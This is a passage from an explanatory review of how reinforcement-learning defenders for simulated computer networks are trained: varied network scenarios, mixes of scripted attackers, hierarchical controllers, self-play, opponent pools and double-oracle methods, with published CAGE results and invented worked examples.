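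The specialist may have been weak, which would make the curriculum-trained defender's win at the specialist's own task less impressive. Training on one hard task from the start gives a learner few successes to build on, and Molina-Markham and colleagues found that defenders from the curriculum reached higher performance with less training. The curriculum may therefore have won because it made learning easier, rather than because variety stopped the defender from memorising. The attack may also have been more familiar than it sounds, since their list of possible attacker goals includes floods from many machines at once. In a related comparison, after 5 million training steps, the specialist kept services running better when there was no attack, a difference that a company would notice every day.

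Their defender's networks, users, attackers and goals also all varied at once, so we can't tell from the result how much the networks contributed. The clearest evidence on that question is a chart on a poster. In *AI vs. AI*, Miles describes CAESAR, a simulator for training both attackers and defenders whose actions correspond to those of real security tools. Writing many realistic network configurations by hand is slow, so the project had GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, write 80 of them, averaging 24 computers each. The defenders trained on different numbers of topologies and were then tested on ones they had not seen. The more topologies they had trained on, the better they performed.

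This fits the argument, and CAESAR is the only project here that varied the number of networks. However, the poster doesn't report whether defenders with more topologies also had more training, which could account for part of the improvement. If GPT-4 also wrote the test networks, they were new but came from the same distribution as the training networks, which is the mildest kind of unseen condition. CAESAR's defenders also used graph neural networks, so a policy that reads a fixed list of hosts might gain less from the same 80 configurations.

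We know of no study from 2025 or 2026 that varies the number of training networks and holds everything else constant. This may be partly because of how researchers set up their tests. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* lists 11 earlier studies of cyber agents, three of which trained on a new topology in every episode. It argues that results in this field are hard to interpret because size, targets and observations often change together.

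In its own experiment, programs that learn to attack trained on five versions of a network that differed only in the addresses of their hosts and subnets, and then faced a sixth. Those whose inputs contained the actual addresses did much worse on the sixth version, even though its hosts, services and firewall rules were the same. These programs could tell from the addresses which version they were in, so they could benefit from memorising all five. Training on a few variations is evidently not always enough to teach a program which details to ignore.

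### Unrealistic draws and missing cases

The main objection to scenario randomisation is that a random network may look nothing like a real one. For example, Acuto and colleagues' artificial network with 22 nodes had 113 connections, or about ten per node, and 540 triangles, which are groups of three nodes that all connect to one another. Their realistic network of the same size had 21 connections and no triangles. A defender could train on a thousand more dense networks from the same generator and still be unprepared for the sparse one it has to protect.

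Random draws can also miss the scenarios that matter most. Suppose a defender performs very badly only when five settings are all in the highest tenth of their ranges, for example when the network is very large, false alarms are very frequent and users are very active. If the simulator draws each setting independently, this happens on average once in 100,000 episodes, so a run of 25,000 episodes would probably miss it. On a real network the combination could be common, because a larger network has more users, who set off more false alarms.

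Advocates of varied training accept that the choice of scenarios matters. Molina-Markham and colleagues write that the set of training tasks "should not be arbitrary" and that they have not settled which distribution produces the best defender. *Toward World Models for Network Defense*, by several of the same researchers, describes training on broader conditions as only a partial answer to the failure to generalise.

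It is better to base the ranges on what the network's owner does and doesn't know than to widen them. Hicks and colleagues recommend that developers identify their areas of uncertainty before building a simulator, to find out what a defender has to generalise to. They name variations in topology and host behaviour, the likely mix of users and attackers, and the defender's own errors, such as mistaking harmless software for malware. They don't explain how to turn these uncertainties into ranges, but a fairly natural approach is to fix what the owner knows and vary what the owner is unsure of or expects to change.

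A company might know, for example, that it has 12 servers in two subnets behind a firewall, which the simulator can keep in every episode. The number of laptops varies between 180 and 220 as staff come and go, so the simulator draws a number from that range. If the company's logs show between two and ten false alarms a day, mostly on busy days, the simulator should draw the alarms and the user activity together. The defender would then not train on dense random graphs, and it would see busy, noisy days about as often as they really occur. The simulator can draw rare but very damaging cases more often than they occur, as long as the final test uses realistic frequencies or reports those cases separately.

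This makes the scenarios more relevant but harder to produce. Hicks and colleagues note that PrimAITE, a UK simulator, could in principle support training on a wide distribution of scenarios, but only if someone can write enough realistic configuration files describing each machine's normal activity. GPT-4 wrote CAESAR's configurations quickly, but 80 networks from one language model may all reflect the same assumptions about what an office network looks like.

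The approach also depends on the owner knowing what they are unsure about. A forgotten server or an undocumented link to a supplier will not appear in any range, because nobody knows to include it. Attackers are harder to account for than networks, because a company can count its laptops and read its logs but has far less evidence about who will attack it and how. An intruder can also change methods in response to the defence.

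## The case for training against many scripted attackers

A designer who cannot predict the intruder can still train the defender against several attackers. Scripted attackers suit this because they need no training themselves. A defender trained only against BLine sees one short route to the operational server and can earn nearly all the reward by guarding it. If half the episodes use Meander instead, which works through whole subnets, a defender that guards only BLine's route loses points in those episodes. Responding to evidence of compromise, for example by restoring a server when alerts suggest that an intruder has root access, works against both attackers. Training on a mix should therefore favour such responses over habits that fit one attacker.

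The argument has the same weakness as the one for varied networks, which is that the defender can memorise a separate response to each case it trains on. BLine and Meander start from the same foothold, so at first the defender can't tell them apart and needs a response that works against either. Once the alerts show which attacker is present, the defender can switch to a response that works only against that one, and with two attackers it has little to memorise.

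### Three ways to train on several attackers

The simplest design is to train one policy against an attacker drawn at random for each episode. King and colleagues did this for their CAGE 2 defenders, choosing BLine or Meander with equal probability. PPO updated the policy after every 100 episodes, so each batch contained about 50 episodes against each attacker. If the policy had trained against only BLine for the first half of training and only Meander for the second, the later updates could have overwritten what it had learned about BLine.

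Another design trains a specialist for each attacker and a controller that chooses between them. Foley, Hicks and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, describe the version that won the first CAGE competition. They trained one policy against BLine and another against Meander until the rewards stopped improving. They then trained the controller in episodes with a randomly drawn attacker. At every step, the controller uses the observation to pick a specialist, and the specialist picks the action. Cardiff's CAGE 2 defender uses a hand-written rule instead of a learned controller.

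Voting, as in Wolk and colleagues' two ensembles, also uses separately trained policies, but at each step the defender takes the action they most commonly propose instead of relying on a controller's choice. The defender never has to identify the attacker, but the outcome depends on which policies hold the majority. If three of five policies were trained against BLine and two against Meander, the three can outvote the two during a Meander attack.

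### Why the best defender depends on the mix

An example with invented scores shows what a single policy gains and gives up. One attacker, Direct, heads straight for the most valuable server, while the other, Explorer, searches the whole network. The first defender trained only against Direct, and the second trained against both attackers.

| Defender | Score against Direct | Score against Explorer |
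|---|---|---|
| Direct specialist | −10 | −50 |
| Generalist | −16 | −20 |

Let m be the share of episodes in which Explorer attacks. The averages are

Direct specialist: −10(1 − m) − 50m = −10 − 40m

Generalist: −16(1 − m) − 20m = −16 − 4m.

The specialist and the generalist have equal averages at m = 1/6, where m is the share of episodes with Explorer. The specialist has the better average below that value, and the generalist does above it. During training, the designer sets m, and PPO moves towards the policy that does best at that setting. On a real network, nobody knows m, and an intruder who learns that the defender is weak against Explorer's methods can raise m to 1 by always using them.

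If we add an Explorer specialist that scores −42 against Direct and −14 against Explorer, the generalist is six points worse than the matching specialist against each attacker. At m = ½, the generalist still has the best average of the three, at −18, compared with −30 for the Direct specialist and −28 for the Explorer specialist, because it avoids the very bad results that each specialist has against the other attacker.

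A controller could in principle do better than all three. If it always picked the right specialist, it would average −12 at m = ½. When it picks the wrong specialist for a whole episode, it scores −42 or −50, an average of −46. With an error rate of e, its average is therefore −12 − 34e, which falls below the generalist's −18 once e exceeds about 18%.

### The hierarchy that won the first CAGE competition

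Foley and colleagues measured these effects with real defenders in the first CAGE competition, which had a similar network of 13 hosts and the same two attackers and penalties as CAGE 2. They compared their learned controller with each specialist alone and with two artificial controllers, one that always knew the attacker and one that chose a specialist at random.

| Defender | BLine | Meander | Average |
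|---|---|---|---|
| BLine specialist | −10.80 | −61.05 | −35.93 |
| Meander specialist | −38.52 | −7.06 | −22.79 |
| Learned controller | −11.01 | −5.84 | −8.43 |
| Controller that always knows the attacker | −10.70 | −6.12 | −8.41 |
| Controller that chooses at random | −41.68 | −33.52 | −37.60 |

Defenders trained against a single attacker did worse against the other one. The defender trained against BLine lost 50 points more against Meander than against BLine, and the defender trained against Meander lost about 31 points more against BLine than against Meander. The learned controller avoided nearly all of this extra loss.

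Foley and colleagues also claim that the hierarchy "outperforms any of its individual components", which is true on average but not against every attacker. The hierarchy scored slightly worse than the BLine specialist against BLine. It scored 1.22 points better than the Meander specialist against Meander, but most of that apparent gain could be noise. The controller that always knows the attacker runs only the Meander specialist in a Meander episode, yet it scored 0.94 points better than the specialist did alone, which gives some idea of how much such scores vary by chance.

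The random controller did worse against BLine than either specialist. If it had chosen a single specialist for each episode, it should have averaged about −25, so it probably chose again at every step. Switching between two good policies within an episode can evidently be worse than following either one throughout. Voting carries the same risk, since the winning proposals may come from different policies from one step to the next.

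The comparison doesn't include a single policy trained on both attackers, so we can't tell whether the gain over the specialists came from the hierarchy or just from training on both attackers. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which applies the same design to CAGE 2, says that a hierarchy avoids the limitations of a single general policy. It also acknowledges that the design was meant to exploit there being exactly two attackers, and it gives each specialist a different neural network.

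King and colleagues' results suggest that a single policy can do nearly as well as separate specialists. Their best policy trained on both attackers had a CAGE 2 total of −57.30, against −54.57 for Cardiff's specialists and hand-written rule. A defender they trained only against Meander scored slightly worse against Meander than the one trained on both, so training against BLine seems to have helped against Meander too. These policies read the network as a graph, so the result may not hold for a policy that reads a fixed list of hosts.

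### Ransomware gangs and spies

BLine and Meander have the same goal, which is to disrupt the operational server. *Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2025) studies attackers with different goals. It extends Yawning Titan with a ransomware attacker, which is rewarded for controlling at least 80% of the network, and an advanced persistent threat (APT), whose goal is the data on one valuable machine. Both have the same five actions. Unlike the CAGE attackers, they learn by PPO while the defender trains, so the experiment tests a mix of goals rather than a mix of scripts.

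The study compared four training regimes:

- a defender that met only ransomware;
- a defender that met only the APT;
- an "alternating" defender, with one policy and a randomly chosen attacker in each round;
- a "hierarchical" defender, with two lower-level policies and a manager that commits to one of them for a fixed number of steps.

Each training regime lasted 3,500 rounds. The alternating defender faced ransomware in 1,799 rounds and the APT in 1,701, so it had about half as much practice against each attacker as a specialist did. Defenders detected 60% of attacker activity and received false alarms about 10% of the time. The tests used networks of 50 machines with random connections.

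Both mixed regimes did better on average than the specialists. The alternating defender won 31% of its games against ransomware, the highest win rate in the study and better than the ransomware specialist, which had twice as much practice against it. The APT was much harder to stop, and no defender won more than 4.6% of games against it. Averaged over both attackers, the hierarchical defender won 17.6% and the alternating defender 17.25%, a difference too small to favour either design.

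The scores are harder to interpret than the win rates. A defender receives 5,000 points for eliminating the attacker and none for failing, and it loses points for its actions in either case. The hierarchical defender had the best mean score, 383.28. Its wins contributed about 0.176 × 5,000 = 880 points to that mean, so its actions subtracted roughly 500 points per game. Whether the mean is positive therefore depends on a few wins.

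To reduce the influence of extreme results, Galinkin and colleagues also reported the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the games. The alternating defender scored highest on this measure, at −326.01, followed by the hierarchical one at −369.52. But no win can score below a loss, because actions subtract at most 5,000 points per game. If a defender wins less than a quarter of its games, the interquartile mean therefore leaves out every win and reflects only the points deducted for its actions in the remaining losses. If doing nothing carries no penalty, a program that did nothing would score zero, higher than all of these defenders.

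Only the two specialists faced a type of attacker that they had not trained on. Galinkin and colleagues conclude that the specialists' skills transfer, though imperfectly, and cite the APT specialist's results against ransomware. Elsewhere they call its performance against ransomware "truly poor", based on the interquartile mean. The alternating and hierarchical defenders had trained on both types, so their advantage is not evidence of how they would perform against a third type. The experiment supports training on every type of attacker that a designer expects, but it does not show that training on a mix prepares a defender for new types.

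### Mixed and switching attackers in recent work

Most later studies share this limitation. It is hard to avoid in CAGE 2, which has only two active scripted attackers, so holding one back for testing leaves only one to train on.

Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025), in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, generated many variants of the CAGE 2 network and randomly assigned each one of two attackers, BLine or Meander. Their main tests used the same two attackers. To study what they call novel attack patterns, they retrained one defender against BLine alone and tested it on Meander, then did the reverse. This tests how well training against one attacker transfers to the other, but not whether a defender trained on both can handle a third.

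Farooq (2025), in *Adaptive Cyber Defense Through Hybrid Learning*, built a generalist defender by imitating specialists rather than by training one reinforcement-learning agent against a mix of attackers. He trained a PPO specialist against each of two attackers and kept the observations and actions from the best 5% of each specialist's episodes. He then merged and shuffled the data and trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the action from the observation. This generalist beat a defender that always identified the attacker and handed control to the matching specialist.

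The generalist policy probably beat perfectly chosen specialists because it learned only from good episodes. A version that learned from all the episodes did worse, and specialists that Farooq retrained on their own best episodes also beat the original PPO specialists. He writes that the generalists score below these retrained specialists, so the perfect selector was probably choosing between the original ones. If so, the result supports copying good episodes more than it supports mixing attackers. Farooq acknowledges that he did not test the generalist against a novel attacker.

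*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* does include test attackers from outside the training mix. Its network is a version of CAGE 2 with 16 hosts. Three of these, a database server, a web server and an authentication server, don't affect the defender's reward if they are lost. In training, the attacker switches at random, with a probability of 0.5, between targeting these three servers and targeting the hosts that do affect the reward. The test attackers include three BLine variants that know the network and head directly for one or more of the three servers.

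The ordinary PPO defender did well against the BLine variants by the standard score. Over 200 steps against each variant, a program that only monitored the network scored about −4,040, while the PPO defender scored between −295 and −317, a penalty more than 90% smaller. Against two Meander-like attackers, whose targets matched the two halves of the training mix, the PPO defender reduced the penalty by about 82%.

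But the score leaves out the servers that the BLine variants targeted. On a separate measure of damage to those servers, where zero is best, the PPO defender scored 0.83 against one variant and the monitoring program scored 0.85. The defender had learned to protect whatever its reward counted, and training against attackers with other targets did not change that. The experiment also has no defender trained on only one half of the mix, so it can't show how much the mixing contributed to the good standard scores. For its larger networks, the paper names only one training attacker.

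Other work uses an attacker that changes its method mid-episode. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2024) describes RedSwitch, which begins as Meander and switches to BLine after a random number of steps. This can produce situations that neither attacker produces alone. When RedSwitch turns towards the operational server, it may already control much of the user subnet, which BLine mostly bypasses. A BLine specialist has had little practice in that position, so a controller would lack a suitable specialist even if it noticed the switch immediately. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) also studies RedSwitch, and aims to learn the attacker's policy from observations rather than rely on a fixed label.

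### What a controller cannot add

A controller can only choose among its specialists' responses, so it can't place a decoy against a new attacker if neither specialist would place it at that moment. A hierarchy can reach this limit quickly. In Foley and colleagues' results, the learned controller averaged −8.43 and the one that always knew the attacker averaged −8.41, so perfect identification would have improved the score by only 0.02. A new attacker also has to resemble a known one in the features the controller uses to tell attackers apart. Cardiff's rule chose the BLine specialist against Meander when Meander was slowed down.

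Dividing the work by task instead of by attacker avoids part of this problem. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024) describes H-MARL, in which a controller chooses among policies for investigating hosts, recovering them and controlling traffic. The recovery policy trained against one attacker, then continued training against others. It learned a strong strategy in each case, and the paper concludes that defenders can reuse it directly against other attackers. This fits the original argument, because a compromised host needs much the same repair whoever compromised it. Controlling traffic is harder to learn, because blocking an intruder's path can also stop legitimate users from working.

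### Measuring how much attackers differ

Attackers with different names may differ little. BLine and Meander have the same foothold, the same goal and, as Farooq notes, the same exploitation methods. They differ mainly in how they search. Galinkin and colleagues' two attackers have the same actions but different goals. Neither pair shows how a defender would cope with an attacker that has different tools. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) addresses this case by giving CAGE 2 attackers new actions, on the grounds that defenders trained against a fixed set of actions may become less effective as attackers' capabilities grow.

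One way to measure difference is by route. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) compares which subnets the attackers infiltrate against two strong CAGE 2 defenders. BLine concentrates on the enterprise subnet and rarely infiltrates the user subnet, where Meander spends most of its effort in shorter episodes. To turn this into a number, a tester could record the share of each attacker's infiltrations in each subnet and add up the differences:

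route difference = ½ × sum over subnets of |share for attacker A − share for attacker B|.

Suppose that attacker A makes 20% of its infiltrations in the user subnet, 60% in the enterprise subnet and 20% in the operational subnet, while attacker B makes 60%, 30% and 10% of its infiltrations there. The shares differ by 40, 30 and 10 percentage points, and half the sum of these differences is 40%. The result would be zero if the shares were identical and 100% if the attackers never infiltrated the same subnet.

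This measure ignores order and speed. RandomMeander could visit each subnet about as often as Meander does and still cause trouble for defenders trained on Meander's regular sequence. Measuring timing, such as the average step at which an attacker first enters the enterprise subnet, can reveal some of these differences. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors* finds that BLine enters that subnet sooner than Meander, as expected given BLine's knowledge of the network.

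Both measures also depend on the defender. In most episodes that *Interpreting Agent Behaviors* visualises, the second half settles into a cycle in which the attacker exploits a host and the defender immediately restores it. Two attackers that would take very different routes through an undefended network may look similar when a good defender keeps stopping them at one host. A tester therefore needs to run both attackers against the same defenders, preferably including a weak one.

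Attackers' goals are easy to compare when the designer has written them down, but attackers with different goals can behave the same way for much of an attack. An APT may have to take over many machines before it finds the valuable one, and could look like ransomware until then. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, define attacker types by their objectives and then group attackers' policies by performance. They study teams of learning programs in general, not network defence. Nyberg and colleagues also compare attackers by performance, and report that one of theirs reached none of its goals against any active defender. Performance measures how strong an attacker is, but two equally damaging attackers may still require different defences.

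When choosing a training mix, the most useful way to compare attackers is probably by their effect on defenders. A designer can train one specialist against attacker A and another against attacker B, then test both against B. The gap between their scores shows how much of the skill needed against B a defender doesn't learn by training against A. In Foley and colleagues' results, the BLine specialist scores 54 points lower than the Meander specialist against Meander, while the Meander specialist scores only 28 points lower than the BLine specialist against BLine. Meander is therefore the better choice if a designer can use only one of them. Foley and colleagues attribute this to BLine's attack being more efficient but less general.

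The same comparison can help decide whether to add another scripted attacker to the training mix. If a defender trained on the current mix already does as well against the new attacker as a specialist trained only against it, adding that attacker will probably achieve little, but it belongs in the mix if the defender falls far short. This method requires training a specialist for every candidate, and it can only assess attackers that someone has already scripted.

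## The case for training against attackers that learn

A scripted attacker follows its rules even when they aren't working. A real intruder who finds one route blocked will try another, and one who can study the defender beforehand will look for its weaknesses. McDonald's master's thesis at the Royal Military College of Canada, *Competitive Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2023), argues that a defender trained against a fixed opponent will almost certainly learn to rely on that opponent's mistakes. If the attacker also learns, it can exploit any habit that leaves the defender open to attack, so training rewards the defender for dropping that habit.

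*Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (Miles, Farmer and colleagues, 2024) summarises a research programme funded by the UK Ministry of Defence. One of its projects found that defenders overfitted to hard-coded attackers and that these attackers needed reworking whenever the network changed, so the project began to develop attackers that learn. Miles adds that armed forces may be unable to retrain a defender once it is in the field, while their enemies have the money and expertise to prepare new attacks.

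### From the average to the worst case

The argument for learning attackers replaces the average return over a designer's mix with a minimum. If J(π, a) is the return of defender π against attacker a on a given network, the aim is to find the policy that achieves

max over π of ( min over a of J(π, a) ).

The order matters. The defender commits to a policy first, and the attacker then picks whatever hurts that policy most.

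The earlier invented example illustrates the difference this makes. One attacker (Direct) heads straight for the most valuable server, and the other (Explorer) searches the whole network.

| Defender | Against Direct | Against Explorer | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct specialist | −10 | −50 | −50 |
| Explorer specialist | −42 | −14 | −42 |
| Generalist | −16 | −20 | −20 |

The generalist has the best worst case of the three, however often each attacker appears.

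The defender can do slightly better by choosing its policy at random before each episode. If it picks the generalist with probability 7/8 and the Explorer specialist with probability 1/8, and the attacker knows these odds but not which policy was picked, the defender averages −19.25 against either attacker. No other mix of the three policies has a better worst case.

Exploitability measures how far a defender falls short of this ideal. Let V be the best worst-case return that any defender can guarantee. Then, following McDonald's definition,

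exploitability(π) = V − min over a of J(π, a).

If V is −19.25, the Direct specialist's exploitability is −19.25 − (−50) = 30.75 and the generalist's is 0.75. In a real simulator nobody knows either term exactly, so researchers train an attacker against the defender and report how much damage the attacker does or how much training it needed to win.

### Why two learners can go round in circles

Training a defender and an attacker against each other may not be enough to make the defender robust, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose the defender always plays rock. The attacker learns to play paper, the defender switches to scissors, the attacker to rock, the defender to paper, the attacker to scissors, and the defender back to rock. Each of these six updates turned a loss into a win, so both sides appeared to be improving, yet the defender ended where it began. If a win is worth 1 point and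 a loss −1, the defender's exploitability was 1 the whole time. The only strategy with zero exploitability is to choose each move at random with probability one third.

The same thing happens even in a network with only two routes to a server, if the defender has time to guard just one. The defender guards the first route, so the attacker learns to use the second. The defender then moves its decoys to the second route, and the attacker returns to the first. McDonald calls this a strategic cycle.

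The cycle continues because neither side's reward drops when it forgets how to beat an old opponent. When the defender switches from rock to scissors, it no longer beats an attacker that plays scissors, but it isn't training against one. Most of the methods below keep old opponents in training, or train against several at once, so that forgetting lowers the defender's reward.

### Self-play with a single partner

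Self-play is the simplest way to train against a learning opponent. Hammar and Stadler (2020), in *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, describe the procedure for network defence:

1. Give the attacker and the defender random policies.
2. Let them play a batch of games against each other.
3. Update both policies by reinforcement learning.
4. Repeat until neither policy changes much.

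Attackers and defenders have different actions and see different things, so each side has its own policy, unlike in chess or Go, where one policy can play both sides. Each policy is part of the other's environment, so updating one changes the problem the other is trying to solve. There is no proof that training will converge.

Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023) tested this basic version in *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*. They added a defender to CyberBattleSim, a Microsoft simulator that originally supported only learning attackers. The defender can rebuild hosts, block or allow traffic, and stop or start services. Its reward is the attacker's reward with the sign reversed, minus 5,000 points if less than 60% of the network remains available. They trained one defender jointly with a learning attacker and another against an attacker that chose valid actions at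 random, each for 300,000 steps on a ten-node network. They then tested both defenders against an attacker trained separately with the A2C algorithm on an undefended network.

| Defender | Attacker's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 320.6 | 286.5 to 354.7 |
| Trained against a random attacker | 127.1 | 75.0 to 179.2 |
| Trained jointly with a learning attacker | 98.5 | 75.9 to 121.1 |

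The jointly trained defender had the better average, but the second interval contains all of the third, so the difference could be due to chance. A random attacker is also a very weak opponent to train against. A defender trained against BLine or Meander would have been a fairer baseline, but the experiment doesn't include a comparable scripted attacker.

Other results suggest that the jointly trained defender had partly adapted to the attacker it trained with. That attacker scored 96.4 against it, while one trained separately with the same algorithm scored 137.8, although these intervals also overlap. Kunz and colleagues also mention early signs that a defender trained against a PPO attacker does well against PPO attackers but poorly against A2C attackers. Training against a single learning attacker can apparently leave a defender as specialised as training against a single scripted one.

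### Opponent pools

An opponent pool stores old versions of each side and reuses them as training opponents. Hammar and Stadler used one in what they believed to be the first study of self-play in network security. Their game has four nodes. One is the attacker's computer, and the other three belong to the defender, including one that holds the data the attacker wants. Every node has a defence value from 0 to 9 for each of four types of attack, and a detection value, d, on the same scale. In each round the attacker scans a node or raises one attack value by 1, while the defender raises one defence or detection value by 1. The attacker takes a node when an attack value exceeds the node's defence value for that type of attack. A failed attack is detected with probability d/10, and detection ends the game with a win for the defender.

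Both policies trained for 10,000 iterations of 2,000 rounds, and the current versions joined the pool every 50 iterations, so by the end it could hold about 200 versions of each side. The published settings include a sampling probability of 0.5, which suggests about half the games used a stored opponent and the rest used the latest one.

The results depended on the starting network. In two scenarios with strong defences and weak detection, the attacker's win rate stabilised after about 1,000 iterations. In a third, where both were weak, it swung more and more widely. Hammar and Stadler think each policy was overfitting to its opponent's latest changes, the problem the pool was meant to reduce. They report no runs without a pool, so it is unclear whether it helped in the first two scenarios. They also tested the attackers and defenders only against each other, so the results don't show how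 the defenders would do against a new attacker.

Their clearest finding was that defenders learned mostly deterministic policies against a scripted attacker, but when both sides learned, every policy that converged was random. A deterministic policy always takes the same action for the same observation, while these random policies gave several actions a substantial probability. The worst-case argument implies this result, because a predictable defence works well against a script but a learning attacker can find a way round it.

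McDonald uses more of the pool through fictitious play, which trains each new policy against a mixture of past opponents instead of mainly the latest one. He cut the CAGE network to two subnets and limited each game to 12 steps. In each generation, a new defender starts from a random policy and trains against attackers drawn from the pool until it stops improving. A new attacker then trains to exploit that defender, and each is added to the pool for its side.

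In McDonald's example of how this should work, no stored attacker has ever targeted one host in the operations subnet, so no defender has learned to protect it. A new attacker discovers the gap and enters the pool. Later defenders train against it and learn that a simple *remove* action usually deals with the problem, so later attackers have to look for other gaps. Because the old attacker stays in the pool, a defender that forgets how to protect the host loses points.

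After 100 generations, most of the newest policies resembled one another and chose at random among similar actions, though a few training runs still got stuck on poor strategies. Early training scores were misleading. The first defender lost an average of only 0.02 points per game, mainly because it trained against a weak attacker that acted at random.

### Populations of opponents

A pool built from one attacker's history may contain many versions of the same strategy. Population-based training instead trains several attackers in parallel. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) tested whether more opponents make a policy harder to exploit, using two small games unrelated to cyber defence. It used a simpler form of the original method, which also adjusts each learner's training settings.

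Czempin and Gleave trained one main policy against n opponents that had the same design and goal and differed only in their random starting values. They alternated between updating the opponents against a fixed main policy and updating the main policy against all the fixed opponents. Every policy received the same amount of training. They then froze the main policy, now the victim, and counted how many training steps a new attacker needed to outperform it. For each set-up, they trained five victims from different seeds and three attackers against each victim. Victims trained for 25 million steps and attackers for up to 50 million.

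In the first game, Laser Tag, two players on a grid score by hitting each other with a beam. Attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat victims trained by ordinary self-play. They generally needed more steps against victims trained with more opponents (20, 40, 60 or 80), though the results were noisy. Victims trained with 80 opponents took almost twice as many steps to beat as those trained by self-play, but each additional group of opponents added fewer steps than the one before.

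Attackers that kept training eventually outperformed the population-trained Laser Tag policies on average. Against self-play victims, by contrast, the average attacker got worse after about 20 million steps, so self-play looked more robust by the end of the longest attacks. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training an attacker is less stable against a self-play victim. The number of steps until an attacker first wins measures how much training it takes to find an attack, and it can therefore rank defenders differently from the damage an attacker does at the end of training.

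In the second game, Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target and the other has to work it out. Attackers exploited self-play victims here only after Czempin and Gleave added a channel that let the players send each other meaningless signals. Population training then made the less-informed player much more robust, but 16 opponents gave no clear benefit over two. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents a policy needs depends on how many broad strategies a game allows, and that Simple Push allows only a few.

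This supports the principle for network defence but gives little idea of how many attackers to train with. An intruder has many possible routes, tools and goals, which may make the problem more like Laser Tag, but a simulator such as CAGE 2 may permit only a few sensible plans. CAESAR, the UK simulator with networks written by GPT-4, trains populations of attackers and defenders together. However, in the comparison they report, Miles, Farmer and colleagues varied the number of networks and tested every defender against the same population of attackers, so their results give no evidence on how many attackers to use in training.

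There is some evidence that training against adversaries that learn can work better than training on random variation. Czempin and Gleave describe a 2020 study by Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues in which learning adversaries disturbed the physics of a control task. Training against a population of these adversaries produced less brittle policies than domain randomisation did. However, the adversaries could make only limited disturbances, and the benefit of adding more adversaries soon levelled off.

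### The double-oracle method

Pools and populations leave open how often each opponent should appear in training. The double-oracle method answers this by treating the stored policies as moves in a small game. *CyGym* (2025), which presents a simulator for game-theoretic analysis of network security, describes the general loop:

1. Start with a few policies for each side, which may be scripted or random.
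2. Play every defender against every attacker and put the average returns in a table, or payoff matrix.
3. Solve the matrix for its equilibrium, the pair of mixes from which neither side can gain by changing its own.
4. Train a new defender against the attacker's equilibrium mix, and a new attacker against the defender's. These are the best responses.
5. Add both to the matrix and repeat until neither side finds an improvement.

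In the invented example, suppose the method starts with the Direct specialist and the Direct attacker. The attacker's best response to this defender is Explorer, which limits the defender's return to −50. The defender's best response to Explorer is the Explorer specialist. With two policies on each side, the defender's equilibrium mix is the Direct specialist in 41% of episodes and the Explorer specialist in 59%, which guarantees a return of about −28.8. The attacker uses Explorer 47% of the time. Training a defender against that attacker mix produces the generalist, which averages −17.9 against it. Once the generalist joins the matrix, the equilibrium is the earlier mix of 7/8 and 1/8, and the guaranteed return rises to −19.25. If neither side can find a better policy, the method stops.

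Each new defender in this process learns by ordinary average-return training. If σ(a) is attacker a's share of the equilibrium mix, the new defender maximises

sum over a of σ(a) · J(π, a).

Unlike in a designer's mix, the weights come from the matrix, with most weight on attackers that the current defenders perform poorly against. An attacker that the defenders now handle well drops to a weight of zero but stays in the matrix, and it regains weight if a later change makes the defenders vulnerable to it again.

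*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) states that the method converges to an equilibrium of the full game if every best response is exact. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the defender's part of that equilibrium solves the max-min problem. The paper also states that exact best responses are intractable to compute in a large network game, so reinforcement learning supplies approximate ones and the guarantee no longer holds. If training fails to find a damaging attacker, the method may stop too early and produce a defender that only appears safe.

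*An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (Palmer, Swaby and colleagues, 2025) applies double oracle to learning defenders and extends it to several "response oracles", so that more than one learning method can supply the new policies in each round. This reduces dependence on any single algorithm and lets researchers compare different defenders within one game.

Miles's poster reports figures for a similar framework with multiple response oracles, developed at BAE Systems, where Palmer and several of his co-authors have worked. The poster defines exploitability as how much the attacker gains by switching from its current methods to the best new attacker found.

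| Simulator | How the new attacker learned | Exploitability at the start | Exploitability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 2 | PPO | 39.52 | −12.50 |
| PrimAITE | Genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects the best candidates | 0.01938 | 0.0036 |

Both falls are large, but the negative figure is hard to interpret. An attacker can always gain zero by keeping its current methods, so true exploitability under this definition can't be below zero. A value of −12.50 means the newly trained attacker did 12.5 points worse than the attackers already available. The poster's interpretation is that the attacker can't win, which may be correct, but a weak search would give the same result. Repeating the search with different algorithms and training seeds would help distinguish the two explanations.

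### Cost, instability and simulator faults

Training opponents takes a lot of compute. If each of n opponents trains as long as the main policy, Czempin and Gleave's method uses n + 1 times the training steps of the main policy alone. Their 80-opponent policies therefore needed 81 times as many steps, but less than doubled the training an attacker needed. McDonald's cut-down network took about 30 minutes per generation on one machine, or roughly 50 hours for 100 generations.

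Czempin and Gleave reply that the drawback is often tolerable, because a policy's owner can limit how much an attacker can practise against it and usually has more computing power than a casual attacker. They concede that their method probably wouldn't stop a nation-state. Their argument is weakest for the military networks that Miles has in mind, whose likely opponents have extensive resources.

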